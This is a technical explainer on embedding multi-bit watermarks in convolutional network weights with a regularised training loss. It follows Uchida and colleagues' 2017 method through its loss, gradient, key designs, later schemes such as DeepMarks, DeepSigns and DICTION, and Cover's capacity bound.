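# Embedding a multi-bit watermark in convolutional neural network weights with a regularised training loss

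## What a weight watermark is and what it is for

A weight watermark is a message that the owner of a neural network hides in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds to any input. If a suspicious copy turns up later, the owner applies a secret key to the copy's weights and checks whether the message appears. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) described what was, to their knowledge, the first method of this kind. Their message is a string of bits, which they embed during training by adding a term to the loss that penalises weights that would give the wrong bits when the key is applied.

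### The network that carries the mark

The networks classify images. In most of the 2017 experiments, the network assigns a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture from the standard CIFAR-10 collection to one of ten classes. Uchida and colleagues call the network that carries the watermark the host network, and its intended job, here classification, the original task.

Much of the computation in such a network happens in convolutional layers. The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of D grids of numbers. For the first layer D is 3, with one grid each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, S high, S wide and D deep. The layer places the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and writes the sum of the products into an output grid. Then it shifts the filter along and repeats. The finished grid is roughly a map of where some local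 pattern occurs in the picture. A layer with L filters produces L grids, which become the input of the next layer.

A convolutional layer with L filters of size S × S and input depth D has S × S × D × L weights, not counting one additive constant per filter, which the watermark ignores. The layer whose weights hold the message is called the host layer. One host layer had 64 filters of size 3 × 3 and an input depth of 64, so it had 36,864 weights.

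Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network's predictions on labelled examples are wrong. At each step, gradient descent takes a batch of examples, calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Uchida and colleagues used batches of 64 images and went through the 50,000 training images 200 times, or about 156,000 steps.

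A network with many weights can fit its training images too closely and then do worse on new ones. The usual remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that depends on the weights rather than on the predictions. The most familiar, weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a small factor (0.0005 in the 2017 experiments). At every step it pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to the weight's size, so a weight stays large only if the prediction part of the loss keeps pushing it away from zero. The watermarking term is also a regulariser, but it penalises weights that give a wrong reading of the owner's bits.

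Uchida and colleagues argue that deep networks have room for a message because they have far more weights than their task requires, and training can end at many different sets of weights with nearly the same error. The extra loss term only has to steer training towards one of the low-error sets that also carries the message. Li, Wang and Barni (2021) give much the same explanation in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*. The argument rests on general results about neural networks, though, and only training runs with and without the watermark can settle whether it holds for a given network and message.

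People also change networks after training, which can affect anything hidden in the weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, typically on a smaller set of images for a new task, and it takes far less computation than training from scratch. The user often discards the last layers because the new task has different classes, so Uchida and colleagues chose a convolutional layer to hold the watermark instead of a fully connected layer near the output. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero so that the network can run on a phone or an embedded chip, with a threshold low enough to leave accuracy roughly intact. Distillation trains a network on another network's predictions instead of human labels. People usually use it to compress a large network into a small one, but it also lets someone train without labels or imitate a network that they can only query.

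### Watermarks

Digital watermarking is older than its use on neural networks. In an image, the owner can overwrite the least significant bit of each pixel value or add a faint pseudo-random pattern over the whole picture, and the mark is hard to read without the key. Both methods rely on redundancy, since an image can change slightly without looking different. Li and colleagues point out that an image exists before it is marked, so the two versions can be compared, whereas a network's weights may be learned together with the mark. In that case there is no unmarked original, and the only sensible measure of damage is how well the network does its task.

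A zero-bit watermark only shows whether one known mark is present. A multi-bit watermark carries a string of bits, called the payload, and a payload of T bits can take 2 to the power T different values. Ten bits would be enough to give each of 1,024 customers a unique number, and the basic experiments of 2017 used 256 bits. However, according to Li and colleagues, zero-bit watermarks generally survive changes to the host network better.

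Schemes also differ in how much access to the suspect model checking requires. White-box checking requires the model's weights or the values its layers compute on a given input, while black-box checking requires only its answers. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) adapts a well-known black-box scheme to an unusual kind of classifier. The owner uses a key to generate strange synthetic inputs, pairs each with a random label, and trains the model on these pairs along with the ordinary data. Before releasing the model, the owner records a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of the key, on a public ledger or with a trusted authority, so that the pairs can't be invented afterwards. A suspect model that returns the random labels much more often than chance would allow very probably descends from the owner's.

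The method of Uchida and colleagues is white-box, meaning it reads the weights directly, without running the network on any input. Black-box schemes need only the network's outputs, but they have other weaknesses. Most are backdoors, and Li and Liu (2025), in *WGLE*, warn that anyone who learns the trigger can use it to force wrong outputs. A mark carried in the outputs is also of little use if someone keeps the body of a network and replaces its output layers. For this reason, *MeMark* (2026), a scheme for spiking neural networks (which compute with discrete pulses), reads its mark mainly from internal states.

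### Why an owner would want one

Trained models are expensive to produce but easy to copy. In 2017, a very deep image network took several weeks to train on the latest graphics processors. Public collections such as Model Zoo already gave trained models away, and Uchida and colleagues expected people to buy and sell models in marketplaces, as they do apps. In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) argue that the competitive advantage lies in the weights rather than the architecture, since two companies can train the same architecture on different data and get quite different performance. They call trained models intellectual property but leave aside whether copyright law protects them. A watermark can therefore at best connect a file to an owner, and what the owner can then demand depends on the law.

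Model files sometimes leak. Meta released its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but it appeared on BitTorrent within days, according to Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. In January 2024 an unannounced model from the French company Mistral appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to an employee of an early customer and said the copy was watermarked. It is unclear from the message VentureBeat quoted what kind of watermark this was or whether it played any part in identifying the customer. Models can also be stolen from hosting companies. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, suffered a breach that affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete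 models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

In the Mistral case, the vendor had given the weights to several customers, and proof of ownership is of little use there because everyone knows whose model it is. Liu and colleagues base their case on the point that the same mark in every copy shows that an infringement occurred, but not which licensee leaked the weights. A multi-bit payload can identify the licensee because each recipient's copy can carry a different string. Uchida and colleagues had already suggested this in 2017, with one short fine-tuning run per recipient.

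DeepMarks, a later scheme that Li and colleagues describe, builds such a tracing system on the 2017 algorithm. It adds codes against collusion, in which several recipients blend their copies, hoping that no single message survives. A vendor with only yes-or-no marks would have to test a leaked file for each recipient's mark in turn. In the black-box setting that Li and Liu study, each extra test also costs money and may alert the suspect.

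### What it cannot do

A weight watermark cannot show misuse of a model that the owner can only query. This is a serious limitation, because a thief has good reason to keep the stolen file private and sell access to it. Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *VertMark*, treat this as the typical case and conclude that white-box marks are difficult to apply in practice. *ArmSSL* (2026), which covers marking general-purpose image encoders that others build on, raises the same objection. A thief can also train a new network on the original's answers without ever having the marked weights.

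Liu and colleagues are more optimistic and expect owners to obtain the weights through court-ordered disclosure or by buying a copy on the grey market. They call access to weights common practice in commercial copyright disputes, though they cite no case. Their scheme uses a black-box check for the preliminary review and relies mainly on a white-box check once the weights are available. It seems reasonable to use the 2017 method as evidence at that later stage too.

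Opinions on how active this research is follow the same split. Li and Liu wrote in June 2025 that white-box work had diminished because companies now offer models through APIs. New white-box papers have still continued to appear. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, published that July, proposed a defence for weight-based watermarks against forgery and against overwriting with a second mark. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* followed in December.

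Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) still work on convolutional networks in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, where they try to make watermarks survive a 2023 attack that inserts dummy neurons. Liu and colleagues (November 2026) study large language models whose vendors give licensees the weights. That practice gives white-box checking a new use, though the newer schemes increasingly differ from the original. A 2025 survey, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, still cites the 2017 paper.

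### What the 2017 paper asked of a mark

Uchida and colleagues took their requirements from image watermarking and adapted them where networks differ:

- Fidelity: the mark must not make the host network worse at its original task. For an image the corresponding demand is that the picture still looks right. Nobody looks at weights, so their values can change freely as long as performance holds.
- Robustness: the owner must still be able to read the mark after fine-tuning, compression or other plausible changes to the model.
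- Capacity: the mark must be able to hold a large amount of information.
- Security: unauthorised parties must not be able to access, read or modify the mark.
- Efficiency: writing and reading the mark must be fast.

Fidelity, robustness and capacity trade off against each other, and Li and colleagues draw them as the corners of a triangle. For instance, the simplest way to make a bit robust is to spread it over many weights, but this quickly uses up the capacity for further bits.

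The list doesn't require that a stranger be unable to make up a key and payload that appear to match somebody else's model. Cheng and colleagues later included this property, unforgeability, among their criteria, and also required that unmarked models not test positive. The attacks that the 2017 paper expected were fine-tuning and model compression, which an ordinary user might do with no thought of the watermark. The 2018 version added a deliberate attack, overwriting, in which an attacker trains a second watermark into the model to destroy the first.

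The paper also distinguishes three situations in which the mark can be embedded. Two of them use labelled data. In train-to-embed, the owner writes the message while training the host network from scratch. In fine-tune-to-embed, the owner writes it during further training of a finished network. Fine-tune-to-embed suits giving each recipient a different mark, since the owner has to train the network from scratch only once.

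Distill-to-embed is for someone who has the trained network but no labels. It embeds the watermark by training the network further, using the network's own predictions in place of labels. The user Uchida and colleagues had in mind was a platform that distributes models and watermarks them on the copyright holder's behalf.

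## How the message is trained into a layer and read back

In the 2017 method the training loss follows from the rule for reading the message, so it is easiest to start with the rule.

### Reading a bit from the weights

The host layer has L filters of the same shape, which Uchida and colleagues average position by position. They then flatten the averaged filter into the host vector w, which has length M = S × S × D. M is 576 for the layer with 64 filters and an input depth of 64, and 1,152 and 2,304 for the two deeper layers they also used.

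The method averages the weights over the layer's filters to get w because the order of the filters is arbitrary. Anyone can shuffle a layer's filters and reorder the next layer's inputs to match without changing the network's behaviour. Such a shuffle leaves w unchanged because a mean doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Averaging doesn't protect against a shuffle of the preceding layer's filters, however. That shuffle reorders the D grids that enter the host layer, and therefore the entries of w, again without affecting the network's behaviour. The owner would have to undo it before reading the message.

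The secret key X is a table of numbers with one row for each of the T payload bits and one column for each entry of w. The owner fixes it before training. In the version that Uchida and colleagues settled on, each entry is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. With 256 bits and 576 columns, X contains 147,456 numbers, four times as many as the layer has weights.

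To read bit j, the owner multiplies each entry of row j by the matching entry of w and adds up the products. The result is the bit's projection, $z_j$, and only its sign matters for the reading:

$$z_j=\sum_{i=1}^{M}X_{ji}\,w_i,\qquad \text{bit } j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_j\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{if } z_j<0\end{cases}$$

Each row of the key defines a flat surface through the origin of an M-dimensional space, and the corresponding bit depends on which side of it w lies. Multiplying w by a positive constant therefore changes no bit. The size of the projection is the bit's margin, which is how far the projection can move toward zero before the bit flips.

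The rule gives T bits for any layer of the right shape, marked or not. If the weights are unrelated to the key, each bit matches the payload about half the time. The code that accompanies the 2017 paper, yu4u's *dnn-watermark*, includes a command that reads a message from an unmarked network, with a comment that the result is meaningless.

### The embedding loss

The obvious thing to penalise during training is the number of wrong bits, but gradient descent can't work with that number. A tiny change in a weight almost never flips a bit, so the count is flat nearly everywhere and has no slope to follow. Uchida and colleagues replace the hard sign with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

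$$y_j=\sigma(z_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_j}}$$

The value $y_j$ is above 0.5 when the projection is positive and below 0.5 when it is negative, so it works as a degree of confidence that the bit is 1. The embedding loss is the binary cross-entropy between these confidences and the payload b:

$$E_R(w)=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big(b_j\log y_j+(1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\Big)$$

For a bit that should be 1, the second term is zero and the penalty is −log $y_j$. The penalty is 2.13 for a projection of −2, 0.69 for 0, 0.13 for 2 and less than 0.01 for 5. For a bit that should be 0, the penalties are the same with the signs of the projections reversed. The penalty keeps falling after the bit becomes correct, so training builds up a margin. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020) note in *Adam and the Ants* that the sigmoid drives the projections towards plus or minus infinity, although each only needs to be on the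 correct side of zero.

The printed formula sums the loss over the bits, but some of the loss values in the 2017 paper only make sense as averages per bit. For a network without a watermark, Uchida and colleagues report an embedding loss of 1.066 and a bit error rate, the share of payload bits read wrongly, of 0.531. With 256 bits, that means 136 wrong bits. Each wrong bit adds at least 0.69 to the loss, so the sum would be above 94. The difference matters for anyone reusing their settings, because averaging over 256 bits makes the watermark term 256 times weaker than summing.

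Training then minimises the usual loss and the embedding loss together:

$$E(w)=E_0(w)+\lambda E_R(w)$$

Here $E_0$ is the loss for the original task, image classification, and λ is the trade-off weight, which Uchida and colleagues set to 0.01. Their code implements the watermark as a custom regulariser on one layer, where weight decay would normally go, and leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged. According to yu4u, the code needs a 2016 version of Keras because later versions dropped support for custom regularisers.

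The embedding loss has the same form as the loss of a perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a sigmoid. Training a perceptron normally means learning the weights that connect many inputs to their known labels. Here the rows of the key X serve as the inputs, the payload bits as the labels, and the host vector w as the weights to learn. Nagai and colleagues warn that this may be confusing, since in the usual notation w is the input and X is what training adjusts. In watermarking, training updates w and keeps X fixed.

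In *DICTION*, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022) trained an actual perceptron on the rows of the key, penalising the distance between its weights and the host vector. The perceptron and the host network can then have different learning rates and optimisers. The paper reports exactly the same performance as the original scheme.

### The gradient

To see how the loss moves the weights, take one bit and work outwards. The derivative of its penalty with respect to $y_j$ is

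$$\frac{\partial E_R}{\partial y_j}=-\frac{b_j}{y_j}+\frac{1-b_j}{1-y_j}=\frac{y_j-b_j}{y_j(1-y_j)}$$

The sigmoid's own derivative is $y_j(1-y_j)$, which cancels the denominator, so the derivative with respect to the projection is simply $y_j-b_j$. This is the error in the confidence. It is negative if the bit should be 1 and the projection has to rise, positive if the bit should be 0 and the projection has to fall, and close to zero once the bit has a large margin. The projection changes by $X_{ji}$ for each unit of $w_i$. Adding up over all bits gives

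$$\frac{\partial E_R}{\partial w_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{T}X_{ji}\,(y_j-b_j),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_w E_R=X^{\top}(y-b)$$

Each step of gradient descent adds a mixture of the key's rows to w. A bit that is badly wrong contributes almost a full copy of its row, while one that is already safely correct contributes almost nothing.

The host vector is an average, however, and training adjusts the individual filters. Write $W_{il}$ for the weight at position i of filter l. Since $w_i$ is the sum of the L weights at position i divided by L, a unit change in any one of them changes $w_i$ by 1/L. The chain rule then gives

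$$\frac{\partial E_R}{\partial W_{il}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{T}X_{ji}\,(y_j-b_j)$$

The right-hand side includes the fixed factor 1/L but doesn't depend on l, so every filter receives the same update. The filters' mean moves by that amount too, 1/L as fast as if training adjusted w directly. With 64 filters and λ = 0.01, the factor in front of the key's mixture is 0.01/64, or about 0.00016, before the learning rate is applied. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González get the same factor by writing the averaging as a matrix with entries of 1/L and combining it with the key, which gives one long key that applies to the raw weights.

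The embedding loss applies the same shift to every filter, so it never changes the differences between filters. This shift adds the same extra pattern to each of the L output grids. The task loss still determines how the filters differ.

### An example by hand

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the key has rows (1, −1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, −1, 1), the two-bit payload is (1, 0), and the four-entry host vector w starts at (0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3).

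The projections are

- first bit: 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 + 0 = −0.15, which reads as 0 and should be 1;
- second bit: 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.65, which reads as 1 and should be 0.

Both bits are wrong. The sigmoid turns the projections into confidences of 0.463 and 0.657, so the errors y − b are 0.463 − 1 = −0.537 and 0.657 − 0 = 0.657. The gradient for each entry of w is the first error times the key's first row plus the second error times its second row:

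- entry 1: 1 × (−0.537) + 0.5 × 0.657 = −0.209
- entry 2: −1 × (−0.537) + 1 × 0.657 = 1.194
- entry 3: 0.5 × (−0.537) − 1 × 0.657 = −0.926
- entry 4: 0 × (−0.537) + 1 × 0.657 = 0.657

Now take one step of size 0.3 against the gradient, on the embedding loss alone. The host vector becomes about (0.163, −0.158, 0.178, 0.103), and both bits come out right:

| | First bit (should be 1) | Second bit (should be 0) | Total |
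|---|---|---|---|
| Projection before | −0.15 | 0.65 | |
| Confidence before | 0.463 | 0.657 | |
| Loss before | 0.77 | 1.07 | 1.84 |
| Projection after | 0.41 | −0.15 | |
| Confidence after | 0.601 | 0.462 | |
| Loss after | 0.51 | 0.62 | 1.13 |

A second step of the same size takes the projections to about 0.82 and −0.72 and the loss to 0.76. The reading was already correct after the first step, so the second only increases the margins.

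The example also shows how bits interfere. The dot product of the two rows is 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = −1, so any movement that raises one projection tends to lower the other. This helps with the payload (1, 0), because the first projection should rise and the second should fall. With the payload (1, 1), both projections should rise, and the same step would have raised the first by only 0.26 instead of 0.56.

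In a real layer, the step applies to the filters. If this layer had two filters, each would receive half of the gradient, and moving w as far as above would take a step size of 0.6. The task loss would also change the same weights at every training step, possibly in the opposite direction.

### Three designs for the key

Any table of the right size could serve as the key. Uchida and colleagues compared three kinds.

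In the direct design, each row contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so the projection is one entry of the host vector and the bit is given by that entry's sign. With the example's starting vector, a row with its 1 in the third place gives −0.1, which is read as a 0 bit. To embed a 1 bit there, training has to make that averaged weight positive and keep it positive.

The difference design puts a 1 and a −1 in each row, with zeros elsewhere, so each bit depends on which of two averaged weights is larger. For the example vector, a row with 1 in the first position and −1 in the fourth would give 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, which is again read as a 0.

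In the random design, the entries of X are normally distributed, so practically none are zero. Every entry of w therefore contributes to every bit, and each bit is spread over the whole vector. Watermarking researchers call this spread spectrum, and Li and colleagues describe X as a spreading matrix whose rows point in pseudo-random directions.

The 256 bits can share the same 576 numbers without garbling each other because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of a row with itself is about 576, while the dot product of two different rows is typically around 24 in size, positive or negative. Pushing w along one row therefore moves that row's projection about 24 times as much as it moves any other.

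The key's rows are only nearly perpendicular, so each bit picks up small overlaps from the other 255, and these add up. Suppose the owner started from a host vector of zeros and added every row once, with a plus sign for a one and a minus sign for a zero. The overlaps would add a random disturbance of about 383 to a signal of 576, and roughly one bit in fifteen would come out wrong. The first step of training is very close to this. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González show that, while the projections are small, the gradient is approximately a constant multiple of the sum of the key's rows, plus a small correction that depends on w. Later steps correct the errors because the wrong bits contribute more to the gradient than the right ones, and w keeps moving until the overlaps no longer matter. Li and colleagues connect this to what the older literature calls informed embedding, which takes the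 host into account while writing the message and can reach zero errors where a fixed pattern can't.

The random key also needs much smaller changes to the weights. To give all 256 bits a margin of 1, starting from projections of zero, a direct key requires moving 256 entries of w by 1 each, whereas with a random key, moving all 576 entries by about 0.04 each is enough. Consistent with this, Uchida and colleagues found the random design the easiest to embed, with the lowest embedding loss of the three, and used it in all their later experiments.

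Part of this advantage comes from scale, however. A random row has a length of about 24 and a direct row a length of 1, so moving the weights the same distance along the row changes the projection about 24 times as much with a random key. A direct key with 24 in place of each 1 would also need movements of only about 0.04. Uchida and colleagues compared only the unscaled designs, so their results can't separate the effect of spreading from that of scale. Unlike rescaling, spreading also keeps each bit from depending on one particular weight. Changing a few entries of w shifts every projection a little, whereas with a direct key it erases the bits in those entries.

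In their experiments, Uchida and colleagues used a payload of all ones. With a random key this loses no generality, because reversing the sign of a whole row changes its target bit from 0 to 1, and a row of normal draws with its signs reversed is still a row of normal draws. With a direct key the choice matters, since a payload of ones pushes all the chosen weights upwards, while a mixed payload would push some up and others down.

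### Why the task should suffer little

Uchida and colleagues expected the watermark to do little harm to the classifier because training can end in many good solutions. They took this premise from theoretical work on local minima, which are sets of weights that no small change improves.

Training has to create a solution that carries the message, presumably by altering one it would have reached anyway, rather than literally pick one from many good solutions. For a random key, any given solution found without the watermark has a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of encoding a particular 256-bit message, so even a large set of such solutions is unlikely to contain one that does.

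Near a good solution, training must be able to move the weights in the directions the key requires without losing accuracy, or the remaining weights must be able to compensate. This seems plausible because the embedding loss pushes only along linear combinations of the key's rows, and identically in every filter, so a 256-bit payload takes up at most 256 independent directions. The host layer has 36,864 weights, and the network has many other layers that carry no mark.

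To test embedding when the rest of the network cannot adapt, Uchida and colleagues took a trained network and changed only the host vector, minimising the embedding loss plus half the squared distance from the original w, without using any images. With a trade-off weight of 1, a third of the bits were still wrong. With a weight of 10, all the bits were right, but the classifier's test error rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. Moving the weights along the key's directions therefore raises the test error if nothing compensates for it. This is why the mark is embedded during training, when the task loss can correct for the change as it happens. Li and colleagues add that it is hard to estimate in advance how a direct change to the weights will affect a network's performance.

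The argument applies only to the original task. It doesn't imply that the marked weights look like ordinary weights, or establish how many bits a layer can hold before the free directions are used up.

### The general scheme

Most of the white-box methods that followed keep the plan of 2017 and exchange its parts. Bellafqira and Coatrieux put the plan into a general form with four choices. The owner chooses

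1. some features of the network, meaning numbers that a secret rule picks out or calculates from it;
2. an extractor, a function that turns the features into a message with the help of a secret key;
3. a distance between the extracted message and the intended one;
4. a weight λ, with which this distance enters the training loss.

In symbols, the loss is

$$E=E_0+\lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Proj}(\mathrm{Ext}(\text{network})),\,b\big)$$

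where Ext picks the features, Proj is the extractor and d is the distance. For the method of Uchida and colleagues, the features are the averaged filters of a chosen layer, the extractor is multiplication by X followed by a sigmoid, and the distance is binary cross-entropy. Reading uses the same features and extractor and rounds the result to bits.

In this form, the owner can keep secret both which features to read and how to read them. In the 2017 method, the first is little more than the choice of a layer, and a network has a limited number of layers, so nearly all of the secrecy depends on X.

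Li and colleagues change only the extractor, replacing the sigmoid with a periodic function and keeping the averaged filters, the random key and the cross-entropy. Projection values then fall into narrow bands that alternate between 0 and 1, so training only has to move a projection into the nearest band for the right bit, instead of across zero. At the setting they tested, each band is about 0.31 wide, so a projection never has to move more than about 0.16 to reach a correct band. The narrow bands also limit the margin, the distance from a projection to the nearest band edge, to about 0.16, whereas the sign rule sets no such limit.

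The same method can also use different features. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021) uses the same cross-entropy and a random key with entries between −1 and 1, but its features are gradients. The owner picks a target class and a secret set of neurons, then measures how strongly the classification loss responds to changes in those neurons, on average over images of that class.

Li and colleagues call a mark static if the owner reads it directly from the weights and dynamic if the owner has to run the network on chosen inputs. The 2017 method and the periodic-extractor method are static. The gradient method is dynamic because its features are calculated from images. Static marks are always white-box, while dynamic marks can be white-box or black-box.

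### DeepMarks

*DeepMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) keeps the averaged filters and the random key but gives each recipient of the model a different message. It starts from a trained network and embeds the message during five more passes through the training data.

The messages come from a codebook meant to withstand collusion. The smallest version has seven users with seven-bit codes, such as 1100110 for user 6. The owner converts the bits of a user's code to plus and minus ones, then uses them as the coefficients of seven secret, mutually perpendicular vectors. The weighted sum of these vectors is the user's fingerprint. Training then reduces the mean squared error between the projections Xw and the fingerprint.

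The choice of distance matters when users collude by averaging their weights. Cross-entropy only pushes each projection to the correct side of zero, so the margins may differ a great deal from bit to bit, whereas squared error pushes each projection toward a particular value. Averaging two users' weights also averages their projections and coefficients. The averaged coefficient is 1 where both codes have a 1, −1 where both have a 0, and 0 where they differ. The owner counts a position as 1 only if its value exceeds a threshold, 0.85 in the experiments, which leaves exactly the positions where all colluders have a 1. For users 6 and 7 that gives 1100000, which no other pair of users in the codebook produces.

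Larger codebooks work the same way. One with 31-bit codes serves 31 users and identifies up to five colluders with certainty, provided the projections come out as intended. Chen and colleagues compared it with 31 separate marks made by the 2017 method, in a test where three users averaged the weights of the marked layer. DeepMarks identified the colluders every time, and the separate marks did so in 3.84% of cases. The 2017 method has no procedure for finding colluders, so they picked at random among all the groups that fitted the blended message, and the 3.84% figure depends on that choice. Even so, the result shows that giving each customer a different string is weak protection if customers cooperate.

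### DeepSigns

In *DeepSigns*, Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) embed the message in a layer's activations, the values it computes for a given input, instead of in its weights. They reason that activations should leave more freedom for hiding the message because they depend on the input as well as the weights.

This method models the activations of each image class in a chosen layer of the trained network as a roughly bell-shaped cloud centred on their average. The owner secretly selects one or more classes and assigns a string of bits to each. Multiplying a class's centre by a random matrix and applying a sigmoid gives the bits, as with w and X.

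Training adds two terms to the usual loss, each with a weight of 0.01. The first pulls each image's activations towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres, so that the classes form compact, well-separated clusters. The second is the cross-entropy between the extracted bits and the payload. To read the mark, the owner runs a secret set of training images from the selected classes (about 1% of the training data in the experiments) through the suspect network, averages the activations and applies the matrix. The owner therefore needs the network's activations for those images, or the network itself.

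Bellafqira and Coatrieux object that the watermark conflicts with the task loss. The secret images are ordinary members of their class, but the watermark requires their average activation to lie somewhere unusual, while the task loss pushes their activations towards those of the other images in the class. Further training can then pull the activations back and erase the mark. They also point out that many networks pass their activations through a function that turns negative values into zero, whereas the centres that solve the watermark's equations generally need negative entries. They had to read the values before that function to reproduce the published performance. The promised freedom also seems limited in practice. In the experiments of Rouhani and colleagues, each selected class carried 4 bits in two of the three networks and 128 in the third.

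### DICTION

Bellafqira and Coatrieux's own scheme also reads activations, but it changes both the inputs and the extractor. Instead of training images, the owner uses noise images, with every pixel drawn at random from a normal distribution. The network's task doesn't involve such images, so the watermark can shape the network's response to them without disturbing its response to real ones. The owner also doesn't need to keep secret images, because the mean and spread of the noise are enough to make new ones at any time.

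A small three-layer neural network replaces the random matrix X. Its input is a secret selection of the activations, in a secret order. X is fixed in advance, but the owner trains this network together with the host network so that the small network outputs the message.

If it were trained only on that goal, the extractor could learn to output the payload for any input. The owner therefore also trains it to output a different, random string from the activations of the original, unmarked network. Bellafqira and Coatrieux compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and a second learns to tell them from genuine ones. The comparison is loose because the marked network and the extractor cooperate. RIGA, an earlier scheme, applies the same kind of trained extractor to the weights.

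In tests on four image classifiers, DICTION recovered all 256 bits correctly. Bellafqira and Coatrieux's reimplementation of DeepSigns did the same on three of them but misread 12.5% of the bits on the fourth, where the marked layer had only 64 activations.

An owner using a 2017-style mark can draw the key before the network exists, so the key can't have been fitted to that network. In DICTION the key is a trained extractor that takes its final form only at the end of training. An extractor flexible enough to read 256 bits from activations is probably also flexible enough to learn to read them from somebody else's model. The random-string term guards against this for only one unmarked network, the owner's original.

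## How many bits fit and how likely a chance match is

Because the 2017 key is random, probability theory can predict, before any network is trained, how many bits a layer can hold. It also gives the probability that an unmarked network matches a payload by chance.

### Which messages a layer can carry

Each of the T payload bits fixes the sign of one projection of the host vector w, which gives T inequalities in the M entries of w. Whether these inequalities have a solution depends only on the key and the payload. If they have none, training cannot embed the message without errors. Even when a solution exists, training may fail to find it, because the task loss also changes the same weights.

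Each of the key's T rows defines a hyperplane, and together these hyperplanes divide the space of possible host vectors into regions. All vectors in a region give the same message, and different regions give different messages, so the number of regions is the number of messages the layer can carry under this key. With M = 2, the space is a plane, and T lines through the origin divide it into 2T wedges. Three lines make six wedges, so two of the eight 3-bit messages are unreachable.

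For larger M, write C(T, M) for the number of regions and add one more row. Its surface splits every region that it passes through and leaves the others whole. The new surface has M − 1 dimensions, and the T old surfaces cut it into C(T, M − 1) pieces, one for each region that it splits. So

$$C(T+1,M)=C(T,M)+C(T,M-1)$$

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, sketches this argument, which goes back to the nineteenth-century geometer Schläfli. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, solves the recursion step by step, starting from the two regions that a single row makes. Dividing the result by the 2ᵀ possible messages gives the probability that a payload chosen at random fits:

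$$P(T,M)=2^{\,1-T}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\binom{T-1}{k}$$

This is also the probability that T − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than M heads. It is 1 when T is at most M, because there are too few tosses to reach M heads, and exactly one half at T = 2M, by symmetry. It then falls towards zero, and the drop gets steeper, relative to the size of the layer, as M grows. For M = 576, the probability is 99% at about 1,076 bits, 50% at 1,152 and 1% at about 1,234 (calculated here). Cover summarises this as a capacity of two patterns per adjustable weight, which here means two bits per entry of w.

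The formula requires that any M or fewer rows of the key be linearly independent. A key with entries drawn from a normal distribution meets this condition with probability 1. The direct design fails it once T exceeds M, because at least two bits must then use the same entry of w and can't differ.

The all-ones payload of the 2017 experiments fits if all T rows lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Cover and Efron credit Wendel with showing that this has probability C(T, M)/2ᵀ when the rows come from a distribution symmetric about the origin.

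The test is fair only because the decoder has no constant term. A large positive constant added to every projection would make any layer decode to a payload of all ones.

### The published payload tests

Uchida and colleagues advised a stricter limit, keeping T below M, because the embedding problem is overdetermined beyond that point. This would be right if every projection had to equal a particular number, since T equations in M unknowns generally have no solution when T is larger than M. The limit applies to DeepMarks, which pulls each projection towards a set value. A sign condition is much looser because it rules out only half of the possible values.

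The 2017 paper supported its rule with embedding losses and test errors. In 2018 Nagai and colleagues kept the rule but added bit error rates (BERs), which show that it is not a hard limit. They read 1,024 bits without error from a layer with M = 576, and the BER reached 0.28 only at 2,048 bits. Li and colleagues extended the tests to 4,096 bits, the largest payload they tried. The most bits they could read without error from the three layers were 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. The table compares these results with Cover's formula. The losses are from Nagai and colleagues, the BERs are from the survey, and the probabilities are calculated here.

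| M | Payload T | T/M | Probability that a payload fits | Bit error rate | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 512 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| 576 | 1,024 | 1.78 | above 0.9999 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 576 | 2,048 | 3.56 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 28.3% | 0.535 |
| 576 | 4,096 | 7.11 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 29.1% | not reported |
| 1,152 | 1,024 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| 1,152 | 2,048 | 1.78 | above 0.9999 | 0 | 0.037 |
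| 1,152 | 4,096 | 3.56 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 26.2% | not reported |
| 2,304 | 2,048 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | 0.031 |
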